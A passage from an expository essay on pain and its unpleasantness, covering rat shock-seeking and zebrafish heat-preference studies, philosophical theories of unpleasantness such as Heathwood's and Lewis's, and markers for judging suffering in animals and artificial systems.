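Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, tested which cells in the central amygdala cause this. When the laser stimulated only cells with D1 dopamine receptors, the rats took an average of 14 to 15 shocks in each of three 20-minute sessions. The controls took 3.2 in the first session and 0.6 in the third. The team removed any rat that reached 20 shocks, so some might have taken more. Stimulating all the cell types together had about the same effect. Stimulating cells with D2 dopamine receptors,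 or cells that release the stress-related messenger CRF, did not attract rats to the rod, though the D2 group had only four rats and the CRF group only eight.

On the fourth day, the team left the laser off, and the D1 rats took 2.1 shocks, about as few as the controls. When the team turned the laser back on the next day, the D1 rats took 11.5.

They were also willing to work to reach the rod. When the team put a barrier the size of a shoebox across the chamber, the D1 rats climbed over it and got a shock about ten times per session, compared with 1.4 times for the controls. In a different chamber without the rod, they poked their noses into holes 35 times in a session when this could produce a sound they had heard near the rod, and 17 times when it could produce a sound from their home cage. They also spent more time with a smell from under the rod than with one from home. (They poked the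 hole that made the sound no more than one that did nothing, although rats in the 2020 study did learn the difference.)

### Did the rats want the laser or the shocks?

The rats might have put up with the shocks to get the laser, if stimulating the amygdala is rewarding in itself. Nguyen and Berridge tested this by letting rats poke a hole or touch a spout to switch on the laser without a shock. Some rats did so hundreds of times, but others never did. The four D1 rats that showed no interest in the laser alone still took 13.8 shocks per session, compared with 17.1 for the other D1 rats. Four is a small sample, but the result makes it unlikely that the laser's appeal explains why every rat took shocks. The rats could also have received the laser without shocks by sitting close to the rod without touching it, but none of them did this instead of touching the rod.

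The team also gave the rats a dummy rod that triggered the laser but delivered no shock. The D1 rats touched it about 20 times and the controls about 26 times, so the laser did not make it more attractive. Nguyen and Berridge conclude that the shocks made the real rod more attractive. On their account, rats come to want a rod strongly when the amygdala stimulation coincides with something that already arouses the brain's motivational circuits, such as sugar, cocaine or a moderate shock.

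Curiosity may be a simpler explanation for the touching. Control rats touched a harmless rod about 26 times, and the D1 rats touched the electrified rod less often, so the stimulation may mainly have stopped the shocks from deterring them. The limit of 20 shocks makes this comparison inexact. The explanation also fits poorly with the chewing, since the rats in the 2020 study chewed the electrified rod but never the dummy. Nor does it explain why rats would prefer a smell they associated with the rod to one from home. But the rod's smell and sound had accompanied both the laser and the shocks, so these tests do not show which of the two had made them attractive.

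### Wanting without liking

Nguyen and Berridge think the rats wanted the rod even though the shocks still hurt. They point out that the rats often flinched from the rod even while the laser was on, and began to avoid it almost at once when the laser was off. In the 2020 study, the same kind of stimulation made rats *more* fearful when the team paired it with inescapable foot shocks. If the stimulation numbed pain, or made shocks pleasant in general, it should have made them less fearful.

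The fear result is the strongest of these arguments. A flinch may be only a reflex, and the avoidance on the day without the laser shows only that shocks were unpleasant *without* stimulation. The rats still took about two shocks that day, so they could have learnt to avoid the rod then, as the controls had on their first day. Switching the laser off would have produced the same behaviour even if the laser had made shocks feel good.

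Nguyen and Berridge also caution that the rats may have wanted the rod but not the shocks. Similarly, a person can long to see a former partner who always makes them miserable without wanting the misery.

The researchers did not directly test whether the rats liked the shocks, so their results are good evidence that the rats approached the rod but weaker evidence that they did not enjoy it. Wanting without liking is still the best available explanation because it accounts for the rats' return to the rod, their flinching and the increased fear in the other experiment.

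People sometimes give themselves shocks too. Nguyen and Berridge cite an experiment by Wilson and co-workers in which volunteers tried a shock and said they would pay to avoid another. Left alone for 15 minutes with nothing to do except press the shock button, several pressed it once or twice, and one pressed it 190 times. Boredom or curiosity could explain a few presses without anyone enjoying the shocks, but it is harder to say what the person who pressed 190 times felt.

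### A compound that drew fish to dangerous heat

In *A novel small molecule, AS1, reverses the negative hedonic valence* (2023), Esancy, Conceicao and colleagues tested 3,752 compounds on zebrafish larvae less than a week old, looking for new painkillers. Each larva could swim between water at 28.5°C, the temperature it was raised at, and warmer water. The team added a small amount of an irritant found in mustard oil that makes larvae more sensitive to heat. Two compounds made the larvae avoid the warmer water less, and a third, which the team named AS1, made them prefer it.

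In tests without the irritant, untreated larvae strongly avoided water at 37.5°C, which can kill them. Larvae given an intermediate dose of AS1 had no preference, and those given higher doses spent most of their time in the hot water. When one wall of a dish released a large amount of the irritant, untreated larvae swam away, but most treated larvae swam straight to that wall. AS1 also reversed the larvae's normal preference for light over darkness.

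Larvae given AS1 preferred the hot side, whereas numbing alone should have left them with no preference. The opioid painkiller buprenorphine removed larvae's preference for the cooler side without making them prefer the hot one. The larvae given AS1 must also have been able to tell how hot the water was, because their preference for the warm side grew as the team raised its temperature from 31.5°C to 37.5°C. They also preferred the dark side more strongly the darker it was. Darkness does not damage tissue, so a compound that only blocked pain would not make it attractive.

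The team also counted active cells in the trigeminal ganglia, the clusters of sensory nerve cells that serve the head. Heat activated about as many cells with AS1 as without it. With only four larvae per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate reduction, but it shows that AS1 did not silence these cells.

The heat test alone does not show that AS1 made hot water attractive. Untreated larvae swim faster in hot water, whereas larvae given AS1 swam slowly in hot water and quickly in cool water. An animal that slows down in one place will spend more time there even if it is not attracted to it. Slow swimming is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because in the other tests the treated larvae headed directly for the irritant and moved quickly to the dark side when the team swapped light and dark.

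### Dopamine and the fish

The larvae ignored or slightly avoided a source of AS1 by itself, so it does not work like a drug that produces pleasure in any setting. The team mapped brain activity and found that AS1 and heat together activated parts of the forebrain that correspond to reward areas in mammals, including some groups of dopamine cells. Most of these areas were not very active with either one alone.

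The D1 receptor was important here too. A drug that blocks it removed the larvae's preference for hot water and reduced or removed their attraction to the irritant and to darkness. Drugs acting on the D2 receptor had little effect in most of the tests. AS1 does not seem to act directly on dopamine receptors, and the team could not find its target. In laboratory tests on 45 proteins found in nerve cells, it bound to only two, both weakly, and drugs that act on those two did not reproduce or block its effects.

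Esancy and colleagues propose that a noxious stimulus normally puts a "brake" on dopamine release, and that AS1 removes this brake. A strong stimulus may excite dopamine cells while also applying the brake. Without the brake, hotter water would then cause more dopamine release and become more attractive to the larvae, rather than leaving them indifferent. The researchers cite work suggesting something similar in mice, where deleting the gene for the melanocortin 4 receptor made normally threatening stimuli attractive. Blocking that receptor in the larvae did not stop AS1 from working, so AS1 probably acts in some other way.

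AS1 may also dull pain. When the team blocked the D1 receptor in larvae given AS1, the larvae lost their preference for the hot side but did not go back to avoiding it. Either the blocking was incomplete, or AS1 has a separate effect that makes heat less aversive without acting through dopamine.

The study's title says that AS1 reverses "hedonic valence", but the team measured only where the larvae went and how fast they swam. The results rule out simple numbness, but they fit the larvae wanting the heat without liking it just as well as they fit a change from unpleasant to pleasant. If dopamine can drive an animal towards something it does not enjoy, as Berridge argues, then evidence that AS1 works through dopamine does not show that the heat felt good. It is also unclear whether larvae this young feel anything.

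### Rat pups and the smell of shock

Very young rats can come to like a smell paired with pain. According to *Developmental Neurobiology of the Rat Attachment System and Its Modulation by Stress*, newborn pups that repeatedly smell a new odour while getting a 0.5-milliamp shock or a tail pinch later approach that odour. They respond to it much as they do to their mother's smell, and about as positively as to an odour paired with milk, warmth or stroking.

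The likely reason is that pups depend on their mother, who sometimes steps on them or handles them roughly. A pup that learnt to avoid her smell would starve. *From circuits to behavior* explains that until about ten days old, pups learn about odours without the amygdala, which older rats need for learning fear. Even in the first week, however, a strong shock or feeling ill can teach pups to avoid an odour.

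*Infant Attachment and Social Modification of Stress Neurobiology* reports that at about 10 to 15 days old, pups that receive the shocks alone learn to avoid the odour, while those that receive them with their mother present come to prefer it. Her presence lowers their level of the stress hormone corticosterone. When researchers restored the hormone, pups learnt to avoid the odour even with her there, according to *Preverbal trauma as a history-dependent response architecture*. Similarly, in a study of children, those who learnt a fear signal with their mother present later preferred it, while those who learnt it alone avoided it.

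These pups approached a harmless odour, and they may have disliked every shock that came with it. The experiments therefore show that pain does not always teach an animal to avoid what accompanied it, but they do not show that pain became pleasant. Pavlov's dogs come closer to showing that, because their response to the noxious stimulus itself changed, but they lost a pain response, which is different from seeking the stimulus out.

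### How to tell wanting from a change in valence

More tests of approach would not show whether the rats and fish enjoyed the stimuli. Climbing a barrier, working to hear a sound and choosing one side of a dish all measure how strongly something attracts an animal. A rat that wanted the rod could pass all these tests even if it hated the shocks. Approach alone is therefore a poor guide to an animal's welfare.

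A better test would look at how animals react at the moment of contact. Researchers could give rats the same shocks with the laser on and off, and compare their facial expressions, calls and stress hormones, since measuring withdrawal alone would not be enough. If the signs of distress were as strong with the laser on, the rats would want the rod without liking the shocks. If those signs disappeared and the rats reacted as they do to food or play, that would suggest the shocks had become pleasant. If the signs disappeared but no such reaction replaced them, the laser might only have dulled the pain.

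The same approach could be used for AS1, but zebrafish larvae have few reactions that might reveal enjoyment. Rats or mice would be more suitable if the compound works in them, which Esancy and colleagues had not yet established. Researchers could then give the animals AS1 together with a drug that blocks the D1 receptor. If dopamine is needed only for wanting, the animals should stop approaching the heat but still show signs of enjoying it when they touch it. If AS1 never made the heat pleasant, they would show no such signs with or without the blocker.

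People can give more direct evidence because they can describe what they feel. Researchers could repeat the experiment with the shock button and ask volunteers to rate each shock for strength, pleasure and unpleasantness, and say how much they wanted another. Someone who kept pressing while rating the shocks as purely unpleasant would be a human case of wanting without liking. If someone instead rated them as strong, pleasant and not at all unpleasant, the valence of the sensation would have changed. The same ratings in the experiment by Leknes and colleagues would have shown whether any volunteers enjoyed the heat while it still hurt.

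## Theories of what makes pain unpleasant, tested on the cases

A rat that keeps returning to an electrified rod may or may not find the shocks unpleasant. Finding out requires both better measurements and an account of what makes an experience unpleasant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers spent most of the twentieth century discussing pain as a way of sensing things, and have only recently paid much attention to its emotional and motivational side. They now have several theories of unpleasantness, which give quite different explanations of why some people do not mind pain.

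### Four theories

Felt-quality theories hold that unpleasantness is part of how an experience feels. In *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, Pallies and Dietz define this type of theory for pleasure, and the same definition works for unpleasantness. An experience is unpleasant if and only if it has at least one of a certain set of felt qualities, and it is unpleasant because it has that quality. The second condition is needed because a feeling might always accompany unpleasantness without making the experience unpleasant.

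The best-known objection, which philosophers call the heterogeneity problem, is that unpleasant experiences seem to have no feeling in common. A burn, an itch and nausea, for example, feel quite different. Kahane, in *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*, answers it by comparing unpleasantness to colour. Red and green look different, yet both are colours, so unpleasant experiences could belong to one type without sharing a single component. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* proposes instead that experiences vary along one dimension, with pleasure on one side and pain on the other, much as temperatures range from hot to cold.

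According to attitude theories, a sensation is unpleasant because of what the person wants. In the version Heathwood (2007) gives in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, a sensation is unpleasant at a given time if and only if the person wants, at that time and for its own sake, not to be having that very sensation.

Each condition deals with a counterexample. Heathwood's examples concern pleasure, which he defines the same way with the desire reversed. The desire must be intrinsic, meaning that the person wants the sensation for its own sake. Someone cleaning a cut with alcohol may want to feel the sting because it shows that the alcohol is working, but that does not make the sting pleasant. The desire must also be present at the same time as the sensation, because a man may long for the sugary cereal he loved as a child and then find it far too sweet. Finally, the desire must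 be about the particular sensation the person is aware of, because someone might wish he were smelling roses without realising that he already is.

Heathwood defines unpleasantness rather than pain because people also want itches and nausea to stop, although these are not painful. He also thinks unpleasantness is what matters morally. He imagines a torturer, Tina, who makes her victims wear itchy jumpers, feeds them rotten food and holds their heads under water, but takes care never to cause anything that counts as pain. A rule against inflicting needless pain should still condemn her.

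On this theory, burns, itches and nausea are alike in that people want all of them to stop, which is a simple answer to the heterogeneity problem. The theory also explains why pleasantness and unpleasantness are opposites. But people seem to want a pain to end because it is unpleasant, so the theory seems to get the explanation backwards. Bain and Brady (2014), in *Pain, Pleasure, and Unpleasure*, report that this is the most common complaint against it. Heathwood replies that people do avoid *future* pains because they will be unpleasant, which on his theory means that people will want those pains to stop when they have them. Once a pain has begun, however, he has to say that wanting it to stop makes it unpleasant. He admits this is counterintuitive, but thinks the theory explains enough to accept it anyway.

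Evaluativism treats pain as a kind of perception. A pain in the ankle represents the ankle as damaged, just as seeing a red cube represents the cube as being there. The experience can be mistaken, as when someone feels pain in a missing limb. Bain adds that an unpleasant pain represents the damage as bad for the person. This connects pain with action, because a person could notice damage to her ankle without caring about it, but would have a reason to act if the damage seemed bad for her.

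Evaluativism has trouble explaining why it makes sense to take painkillers. Bain and Brady note that people have good reason to end an unpleasant pain even when they know their body is not damaged or at risk. If the pain only presents damage as bad, someone who knows there is no damage should be able to ignore it like any other illusion. An evaluativist could answer that having one's body seem to be in a bad state is itself bad, but would then need to explain why.

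Imperativism is Klein's view that a pain is a command to protect part of the body. Unlike a report of damage, a command cannot be true or false. A person can also be unmoved by a command, so imperativism explains what pain is but not yet why it is unpleasant. If suffering consists in negative feelings about the command, a full theory would also have to explain why those feelings are unpleasant, and might need one of the other theories to do so.

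### What the theories predict

The four theories have different implications for asymbolia, the Swedish carriers, masochism and relief. In the relief experiment, by Leknes and colleagues, volunteers rated moderately painful heat as pleasant when they got it instead of something hotter.

| | Asymbolia | Swedish carriers | Masochism | Relief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Felt-quality | The pain has lost its unpleasant feel | No clear prediction, because the urge to escape is not part of the feel | The pain feels good in the right setting, or good and bad together | The same heat feels better |
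| Attitude | The patient has no intrinsic desire for the sensation to stop | If the urge is a desire for the pain to stop, the pain is less unpleasant | The person wants the sensation for its own sake, so it is pleasant | No change, unless people come to want the heat for its own sake |
| Evaluativism | The patient feels the damage, but it does not seem bad | The damage seems less bad, so the pain is less unpleasant | The damage does not seem bad, or something else about the experience seems good | The heat seems less of a threat |
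| Imperativism | The patient receives the command but does not treat it as a reason to act | The command is weaker, or the carriers care less about it | The person enjoys receiving the command | No change, unless the command becomes weaker |

The Swedish carriers could be a serious problem for attitude theories if they find painful heat as unpleasant as other people do but feel less urge to escape it. This should be impossible if that urge is the desire that makes pain unpleasant. Heathwood could reply that he uses "desire" in a much wider sense, in which to desire something is just to favour it, or give it a mental "thumbs up". A carrier might strongly disfavour the heat without feeling driven to move away from it. That reply would save the theory but make it harder to test, because researchers would need a way to measure disfavour other than asking how unpleasant the heat is.

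Nguyen and Berridge's rats raise the same difficulty in reverse. If the laser made the rats want the shocks, and wanting a sensation makes it pleasant, then the shocks were pleasant even though the rats flinched from them. An attitude theorist can answer that the rats wanted the rod, not the sensation. Pallies and Dietz also mention that Heathwood's version of the theory counts only desires that involve "genuine attraction", which would rule out compulsion. But if we can only tell genuine attraction from compulsion by finding out whether the rat enjoys the shock, we must already know whether the shock is pleasant before we can apply the theory.

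The masochism entries depend on whether one experience can be pleasant and unpleasant at once. Bain and Brady point out that an object cannot be both red and green all over, but it can be both red and cube-shaped. Pleasure and unpleasantness would exclude each other, like red and green, if they were opposite sides of a single dimension. A masochist who reports both would then have to be having two experiences or switching quickly between them. Attitude theories raise a similar question, which is whether someone can want, for its own sake, both to have a sensation and not to have it.

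Masochism raises another problem for Heathwood's theory. He tests whether a desire is intrinsic by asking whether the person can give a reason for it. Someone who wants to feel pins and needles because the sensation is interesting has given a reason, so the desire is not intrinsic and the sensation need not be pleasant. By this test, many masochists' desires would not be intrinsic either. The child in Klein's example, for instance, enjoys the ache of a loose tooth because it is new. But Heathwood allows intrinsic desires to have causes, so he could say that novelty causes the child's desire without being the child's reason for it.

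Heathwood accepts that a strange sensation is pleasant when someone wants it for its own sake. In Fred Feldman's example, a scientist makes himself dizzy for research, loses interest in the research, and keeps spinning because he has come to want the dizziness. Feldman thinks the dizziness might still not be a pleasure. Heathwood replies that wanting it for its own sake means being attracted to it, which means liking it, and that liking it means finding it pleasant. He compares people who doubt this to his mother, who finds spicy food painful but would be wrong to conclude that he cannot enjoy it.

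Relief is hard for attitude theories to explain because the volunteers had an obvious further reason to want the moderate heat, since it meant they were not getting the intense heat. A desire held for that reason is not intrinsic, so on these theories it should not make the heat pleasant, yet the volunteers' average rating of the sensation moved to the pleasant side. They may have been rating how glad they were rather than how the heat felt. Bain and Brady describe a similar case, a strawberry farmer who dislikes the taste of ripe strawberries but is pleased to taste one because it means her crop is ready. The volunteers also said that the heat hurt less, which would weaken any desire for it to stop, so their ratings are not strong evidence against any of the theories.

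The brain may also respond to pain by producing pleasure. Bain and Brady describe the theory that an unpleasant experience sets off an opposing process in the brain, which restores balance and leaves a pleasant feeling when the pain suddenly stops. They also cite evidence that people feel pleasure when a mere threat of pain goes away. The volunteers could therefore have felt mild pain and the pleasure of relief at the same time.

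None of the four cases refutes any of the theories, partly because nobody has asked people the right questions. Philosophers have used asymbolia the most, which seems to show that a person can have the sensation of pain without finding it unpleasant.

### Is unpleasantness separate from the sensation?

The argument from asymbolia has four premises:

1. People with asymbolia feel the sensation of pain, as they say they do.
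2. It is the same sensation that other people have when the same stimulus hurts them.
3. People with asymbolia do not find it unpleasant.
4. If the same sensation is unpleasant for one person but not for another, then its unpleasantness is not part of the sensation.

It follows that unpleasantness is separate from the sensation of pain.

The first premise is doubtful because many of the patients had trouble with language, and some may have called a sharp touch "pain". A stroke can damage people's ability to apply a word, even one they have used normally for most of their lives.

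Even if patients with asymbolia use the word "pain" correctly, the sensation may have changed, because damage to the back of the insula might remove whatever makes a burn feel like a burn. Berthier's patients had roughly normal pain thresholds, but that does not show that the sensation itself was normal. Some patients recover, and doctors could ask those with good memory and language whether a pinprick feels different now or only bothers them more.

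The third premise is easier to defend. Even if the patients had stopped caring about their bodies, as Klein argues, unpleasant pain should still have bothered them, but they said their pain did not. The evidence from lobotomy is weaker. According to Kahane, philosophers tend to misreport it, since it is not clear that lobotomy patients were completely indifferent to their pain.

The problem with the whole argument is that "the same sensation" can mean two things. If it means a sensation that feels the same in every respect, anyone who thinks unpleasantness is part of how a pain feels will deny that the patients have the same sensation, because theirs doesn't feel unpleasant. It could instead mean a sensation with the same location, strength and quality, such as sharpness. That describes the patients more plausibly, but the argument then shows only that unpleasantness differs from those three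 features, and leaves open whether it is something else that people feel.

Kahane thinks philosophers have overlooked this last possibility because they assume that anything a person feels must be a sensation. On that assumption, if unpleasantness is not part of the sensation, it must be an attitude with no feel of its own. But people also feel emotions, which are not sensations in a part of the body. So the argument from asymbolia gives no reason to prefer attitude theories to felt-quality theories. At most, it rules out felt-quality theories in which unpleasantness is inseparable from the sensory component.

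Kahane also uses Ploner's patient, who disliked what he felt when his left hand was heated but could not say what it was. Kahane thinks the man wanted to be rid of the unpleasant feeling itself, because he had no definite sensation to dislike. That would be a problem for Heathwood's theory, which requires the desire to be about a particular sensation. But the man did feel something between his fingertips and his shoulder, and he could dislike it without being able to describe it.

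In *Pain and Evil* (Hare and Gardiner, 1964), Hare discusses whether it is logically possible to feel pain and not dislike it. The argument from asymbolia does not depend on the answer, because it concerns a sensation that a person could have whether or not we call it pain. Rainville's hypnosis experiment also supports the argument's conclusion, but it shows only a difference of degree.

### Hedonic inversion

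Attitude theories may imply that two people could have experiences that feel exactly the same, including all their sensations, emotions and conscious thoughts, while one is in agony and the other is having a wonderful time. This would be stranger than asymbolia. Kahane calls it hedonic inversion and does not think anyone can make sense of it.

In hedonic inversion, a burn feels exactly as it does to a person in agony, yet it is pleasant. This differs from being born to feel pain as pleasure. Someone born that way would share only the sensory component of other people's pain, and a burn would feel good to her.

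Pallies and Dietz illustrate this with a man called Bob, who has a terrible day. He has painful haemorrhoids, his employer fires him, freezing rain soaks him on the way home, he breaks a toe, and his girlfriend leaves him. He thinks he is a fraud and cries himself to sleep. His counterpart, Twin Bob, has a day that feels exactly the same, including his thoughts. Pallies and Dietz think it makes no sense to say that Twin Bob enjoyed himself.

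They use the example to pose a dilemma for attitude theories. If the attitude that makes an experience unpleasant always comes with a particular feeling, or set of feelings, that nobody has without it, then unpleasant experiences feel as much alike as felt-quality theories claim. Attitude theorists could then no longer use the heterogeneity problem as an objection to felt-quality theories, although many of them treat it as their main argument. If the attitude does not always come with such feelings, two people could feel exactly the same and have opposite attitudes, so hedonic inversion is possible.

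An attitude theorist might say that people with opposite attitudes would in practice have different experiences. For example, someone who wants to stay at an amusement park will think about which ride has the shortest queue, while someone who wants to leave will think about home. Pallies and Dietz reply that this makes hedonic inversion unlikely, but not impossible. Ordinary differences in taste are not a clear example of inversion either. A person who loves beer and a person who hates it may taste the same thing, but the second probably also feels disgust, so their whole experiences differ.

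One compromise is that either a certain feeling or an attitude is enough on its own to make an experience unpleasant. This rules out hedonic inversion for anyone who has the feeling. But some people would have the attitude without the feeling, and they could still have twins who felt the same and enjoyed it.

An attitude theorist could also accept that hedonic inversion is possible and explain why it seems absurd. People who picture Bob's day probably imagine hating it, so they may have failed to imagine Twin Bob. This objection has some force. But if Bob consciously thinks "I can't bear this", Twin Bob has the same thought while supposedly enjoying himself, so he would be badly wrong about whether he was suffering. Kahane argues that people cannot make this mistake, except perhaps in exceptional circumstances.

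The best reply for attitude theorists is to accept that the attitude always comes with a feeling and stop relying on the heterogeneity problem. Pallies and Dietz themselves doubt that the problem is decisive. They suggest that the relevant feelings might belong together because each inclines a person to continue or stop what is happening, even if the feelings don't resemble one another. Attitude theorists can accept this and still argue that their theory best explains why pleasantness and unpleasantness are opposites.

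Given this reply, both theories would imply that people in agony always have a certain kind of feeling and always want it to stop. The theories would differ only on which of these makes the experience unpleasant. Kahane thinks that disliking a sensation is itself something people feel, so the dislike and the bad feeling are the same thing.

Evaluativists can also avoid hedonic inversion by holding, as some philosophers do, that what an experience represents fixes how it feels. On this view, a pain that presents damage as bad must feel different from one that does not, so two people whose experiences feel the same cannot differ in whether their pain presents damage as bad. Imperativists could say the same about commands. But if suffering consists in a person's attitude to a command, Pallies and Dietz's dilemma applies to that attitude too.

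No patient could settle the matter. Someone who enjoyed being burned could tell doctors that the burn was hot, sharp and strong, but the doctors could not confirm that her whole experience matched that of a person in agony. Her calling it enjoyable would itself be a reason to think it felt different.

### Lewis's madman and Martian

In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), the philosopher David Lewis asked what makes a state count as pain when it has unusual effects or unusual underlying machinery. He imagined a madman whose pain feels like other people's but has different causes and effects. It turns his thoughts to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers, and he has no inclination to prevent it. Lewis also imagined a Martian who reacts to injury much as people do but has completely different internal machinery.

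Two simple theories of the mind each allow for only one of these two cases. Functionalism, in its simplest form, defines pain as a state that injury tends to cause and that tends to cause wincing and avoidance. By this definition, the Martian can be in pain but the madman cannot. The rival theory identifies pain with a particular state of the human nervous system, which reverses the result.

Lewis combined the two by proposing that a being is in pain if it is in the state that plays the usual role of pain in the appropriate population. The madman is in pain because his brain is in the state that makes most humans wince and pull away, and the Martian is in pain because its body is in the state that has those effects in most Martians.

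Choosing the population is the difficult part. Lewis favored a population that is ours, since "pain" is our word; that includes the being; in which the being is not exceptional; and that is a natural kind, such as a species. Humans are the right population for the madman, although he is exceptional among them, and Martians are the right one for the Martian, although they are not us. A mad Martian could also be in pain because it belongs to a natural kind, even though it is exceptional and not human.

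A unique creature has no such population, and Lewis accepts in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) that it calls for different treatment from a member of a kind. If it responds to injury in the usual way, its own reactions can show which of its states is pain. But suppose it is also mad, so that none of its states makes it wince or pull away. It has no fellow creatures in which any of its states plays the normal role of pain, and it has nothing like a human brain, so Lewis's theory cannot count any of its states as pain. Yet it seems possible for such a creature to be in pain.

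In a related objection, critics argue that Lewis's theory lets other people's deaths change what someone feels. Imagine a madman in whom the human pain state has the causes and effects of hunger. According to Lewis, he is in pain because of how that state works in other people. If everyone else died, he would no longer be exceptional, and his pain would turn into hunger although nothing inside him had changed. Lewis's defenders could count the dead as part of the population, but then what the man feels now would depend on past events that might have left no trace in his brain.

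*Of Mice and Madmen* goes much further and argues that a theory like Lewis's leaves it completely open who is in pain and who is in pleasure. One person in a city of millions has almost no effect on what is typical there, so a rule about what is typical constrains any one person very little. The philosopher Michael Raven disagrees with the critics. In an abstract reprinted in Improbable Research's *Raven* (2014), he calls Lewis's theory "infamous but neglected" and offers a version that he says avoids the most prominent objections.

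The theory also gives uncertain answers about real patients. People with asymbolia resemble the madman, because they say they are in pain but do not try to escape it. On Lewis's theory, they are in pain if their brains are in the state that plays the role of pain in most humans. But their brain damage may have destroyed part of that state, and scientists do not agree on what the state is.

Roger, who lost most of his insula and anterior cingulate cortex, is a harder case. If the human pain state includes activity in those regions, Roger cannot be in it. Lewis's treatment of the madman would then suggest that Roger was not in pain when he shouted to get his hand out of the cold water. The theory can avoid this result if the human pain state lies in parts of the brain that Roger still has, or if people with his damage count as a separate population. But if a few brain-damaged people can be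 a population, so can a few madmen, and then the theory would no longer count the madman as being in pain.

Lewis thought his theory covered how pain feels. At the end of the 1980 paper, he writes that "Pain is a feeling" and that any theory of pain is also a theory of what it is like to have it. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (Lewis, 1983), he considers someone who has never tasted Vegemite, a yeast spread, and so does not know what it is like. He argues that this person lacks the ability to recognise, imagine and make predictions about the taste, but lacks no information. The same could be true of people born unable to feel pain. Danziger's patients knew that having a tooth drilled would hurt, but they may not have been able to imagine how it feels.

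### Is pain bad if nobody minds it?

Philosophers disagree about whether pain is bad for a person who does not mind it, leaving aside any damage to the body. Some think pain is bad because of how it feels, and others think it is bad because people dislike it.

The view that pain is bad because of how it feels has two versions. The Sensation Theory, as Kahane calls it, holds that the sensation of pain is bad in itself, whether or not anyone dislikes it. This implies that something bad happened to Anna H. each time an examiner pricked her, even while she thanked him for it, which is hard to believe. The other version holds that only the *unpleasant* feel is bad. *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* defends a view of this kind, on which the negative qualities of experience are bad by definition. On this version, if Anna H.'s pain had lost its unpleasant feel, it would not have been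 bad for her.

Those who think dislike makes pain bad also divide into two groups. Subjectivists hold that a pain is bad only because the person wants it to stop. Objectivists hold that the bad thing is the whole state of having a sensation and disliking it. The two groups seem to agree about anyone in pain now, but Kahane points out that they disagree about future pain. Suppose someone has agreed to an operation without anaesthetic next month and does not care at all about the agony to come. Objectivists think she already has a reason to avoid it, because she will be in a bad state. Subjectivists think she has that reason only if she now wants something that the agony would prevent.

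Subjectivists also have trouble with people who want their own suffering to go on. If only desires matter, the wish for the pain to continue has the same standing as the dislike of it. Objectivists can say the wish is irrational because it is a wish to remain in a bad state.

Kahane accepts the objectivist view and adds that disliking a sensation is bad because of how the dislike feels. This explains why people say pain is bad because it hurts, and why pain is not bad when the person feeling it doesn't mind it. Both those who think pain is bad because of how it feels and those who think it is bad because people dislike it could accept Kahane's view.

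Enjoyed pain is harder to explain, because someone may feel the unpleasantness and still welcome it. Bradford (2020), in *The badness of pain*, compares three views. According to dolorism, pain is bad because it feels unpleasant. This view is simple but does not easily explain asymbolia or enjoyed pain. According to conditionalism, unpleasantness is bad only if the person has a certain attitude to it. This accounts for both cases but explains less well why unpleasantness is bad. Bradford prefers reverse conditionalism, the view that the unpleasant feel makes pain bad but a person's attitude can cancel the badness. On this view, a whipping could be unpleasant for a masochist without being bad for him.

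A severely depressed man might welcome pain because he thinks he deserves it. If any welcoming attitude were enough to cancel the badness of pain, his pain would be no worse for him than a masochist's is for the masochist. It seems more plausible that only enjoyment can cancel the badness, or at least only an attitude that is not itself a form of suffering.

In most real cases, the rival views agree. Someone with asymbolia who feels no unpleasantness also has nothing to dislike, so the pain is not bad for that person on any of these views except the Sensation Theory. The other views disagree with each other only if pain can feel unpleasant to someone who does not dislike it. Lewis's madman may be an example, since his pain feels painful and he has no wish to avoid it. But if Kahane is right that dislike is part of what makes pain feel bad, then either the madman dislikes his pain but is never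 moved to act on that dislike, or his pain does not feel as bad as ours.

Pain that a person does not mind is therefore probably not bad in itself. But someone who says a pain no longer matters may still mind it. Many lobotomy patients said this about their chronic pain and still winced at a pinprick. If the prick felt bad for even a moment, it was bad for them.

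## Judging the welfare of animals and artificial systems

A doctor can ask a patient whether a pain still bothers them and watch for a wince. A crab cannot answer, and a language model, a program trained to predict text, can produce the words "I am suffering" whether or not it suffers. To judge whether animals or artificial systems suffer, people have to rely on markers, which are observable signs that usually accompany suffering in humans.

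We can test these markers on the human cases, because we know roughly what the people felt. A marker gives a false positive if someone shows it without feeling anything unpleasant, and a false negative if someone feels something unpleasant without showing it.

### Seven markers tested on people

Nociceptors are a weak marker of the capacity to suffer. McDermott and colleagues examined three adults without Nav1.7 who felt no pain, although some nociceptors in their skin apparently still worked. Someone without any nociceptors could still feel grief or fear.

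Brain activity can also suggest pain that a person doesn't feel, or fail to show pain that they do. When Salomons and colleagues scanned two people who cannot feel pain, pricks that didn't hurt them still produced activity in the pain matrix. Roger has lost most of his insula and anterior cingulate cortex, so a scan would find little activity there, yet he hated the cold water.

Withdrawal is weak evidence of pain because it can be a spinal reflex, which requires no feeling. Nor does holding still show that pain is absent, since Roger pricks his own finger for blood tests even though it hurts.

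Learned avoidance is harder to explain as a reflex, but it does not prove that a sensation is unpleasant. The man who learnt to heed a tingling in his skin avoids burns, yet he has never found the tingling unpleasant. The clearest example of failing to avoid something unpleasant is the rats that kept returning to an electrified rod, although they probably disliked the shocks.

Trade-offs between harm and reward have a similar problem. An adult who has never felt pain can still weigh a burn against a reward, because she knows that burns damage her hands. Some masochists pay more for a whipping than for sex alone, which suggests that the whipping is good for them even though, if Klein is right, it is also unpleasant.

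Responses to painkillers depend on what the drug changes. In one woman without Nav1.7, her body's own opioids apparently dulled the response to heat, but she may not have found the heat unpleasant even without them. Gabapentin did not help the woman who reported squeezing pain after childbirth, although she disliked the feeling enough to seek treatment.

In asymbolia, what patients say about pain is not a reliable guide to whether they are suffering. Patients such as Anna H. say that a pinprick hurts and then invite another. Ploner's patient reported the opposite, a feeling that was unpleasant but not recognisably pain.

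Combining markers of unpleasantness helps only if they fail in different cases. A patient with asymbolia can have working nociceptors and a racing heart and can describe the feeling as pain, and all three markers would wrongly suggest that the pain is unpleasant. But the patient does not try to make the feeling stop. Sustained effort to end a feeling, when the effort brings no other benefit, is therefore probably the best single marker of unpleasantness, although it will miss people who are too young, ill or depressed to make the effort.

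### Eight criteria for animals

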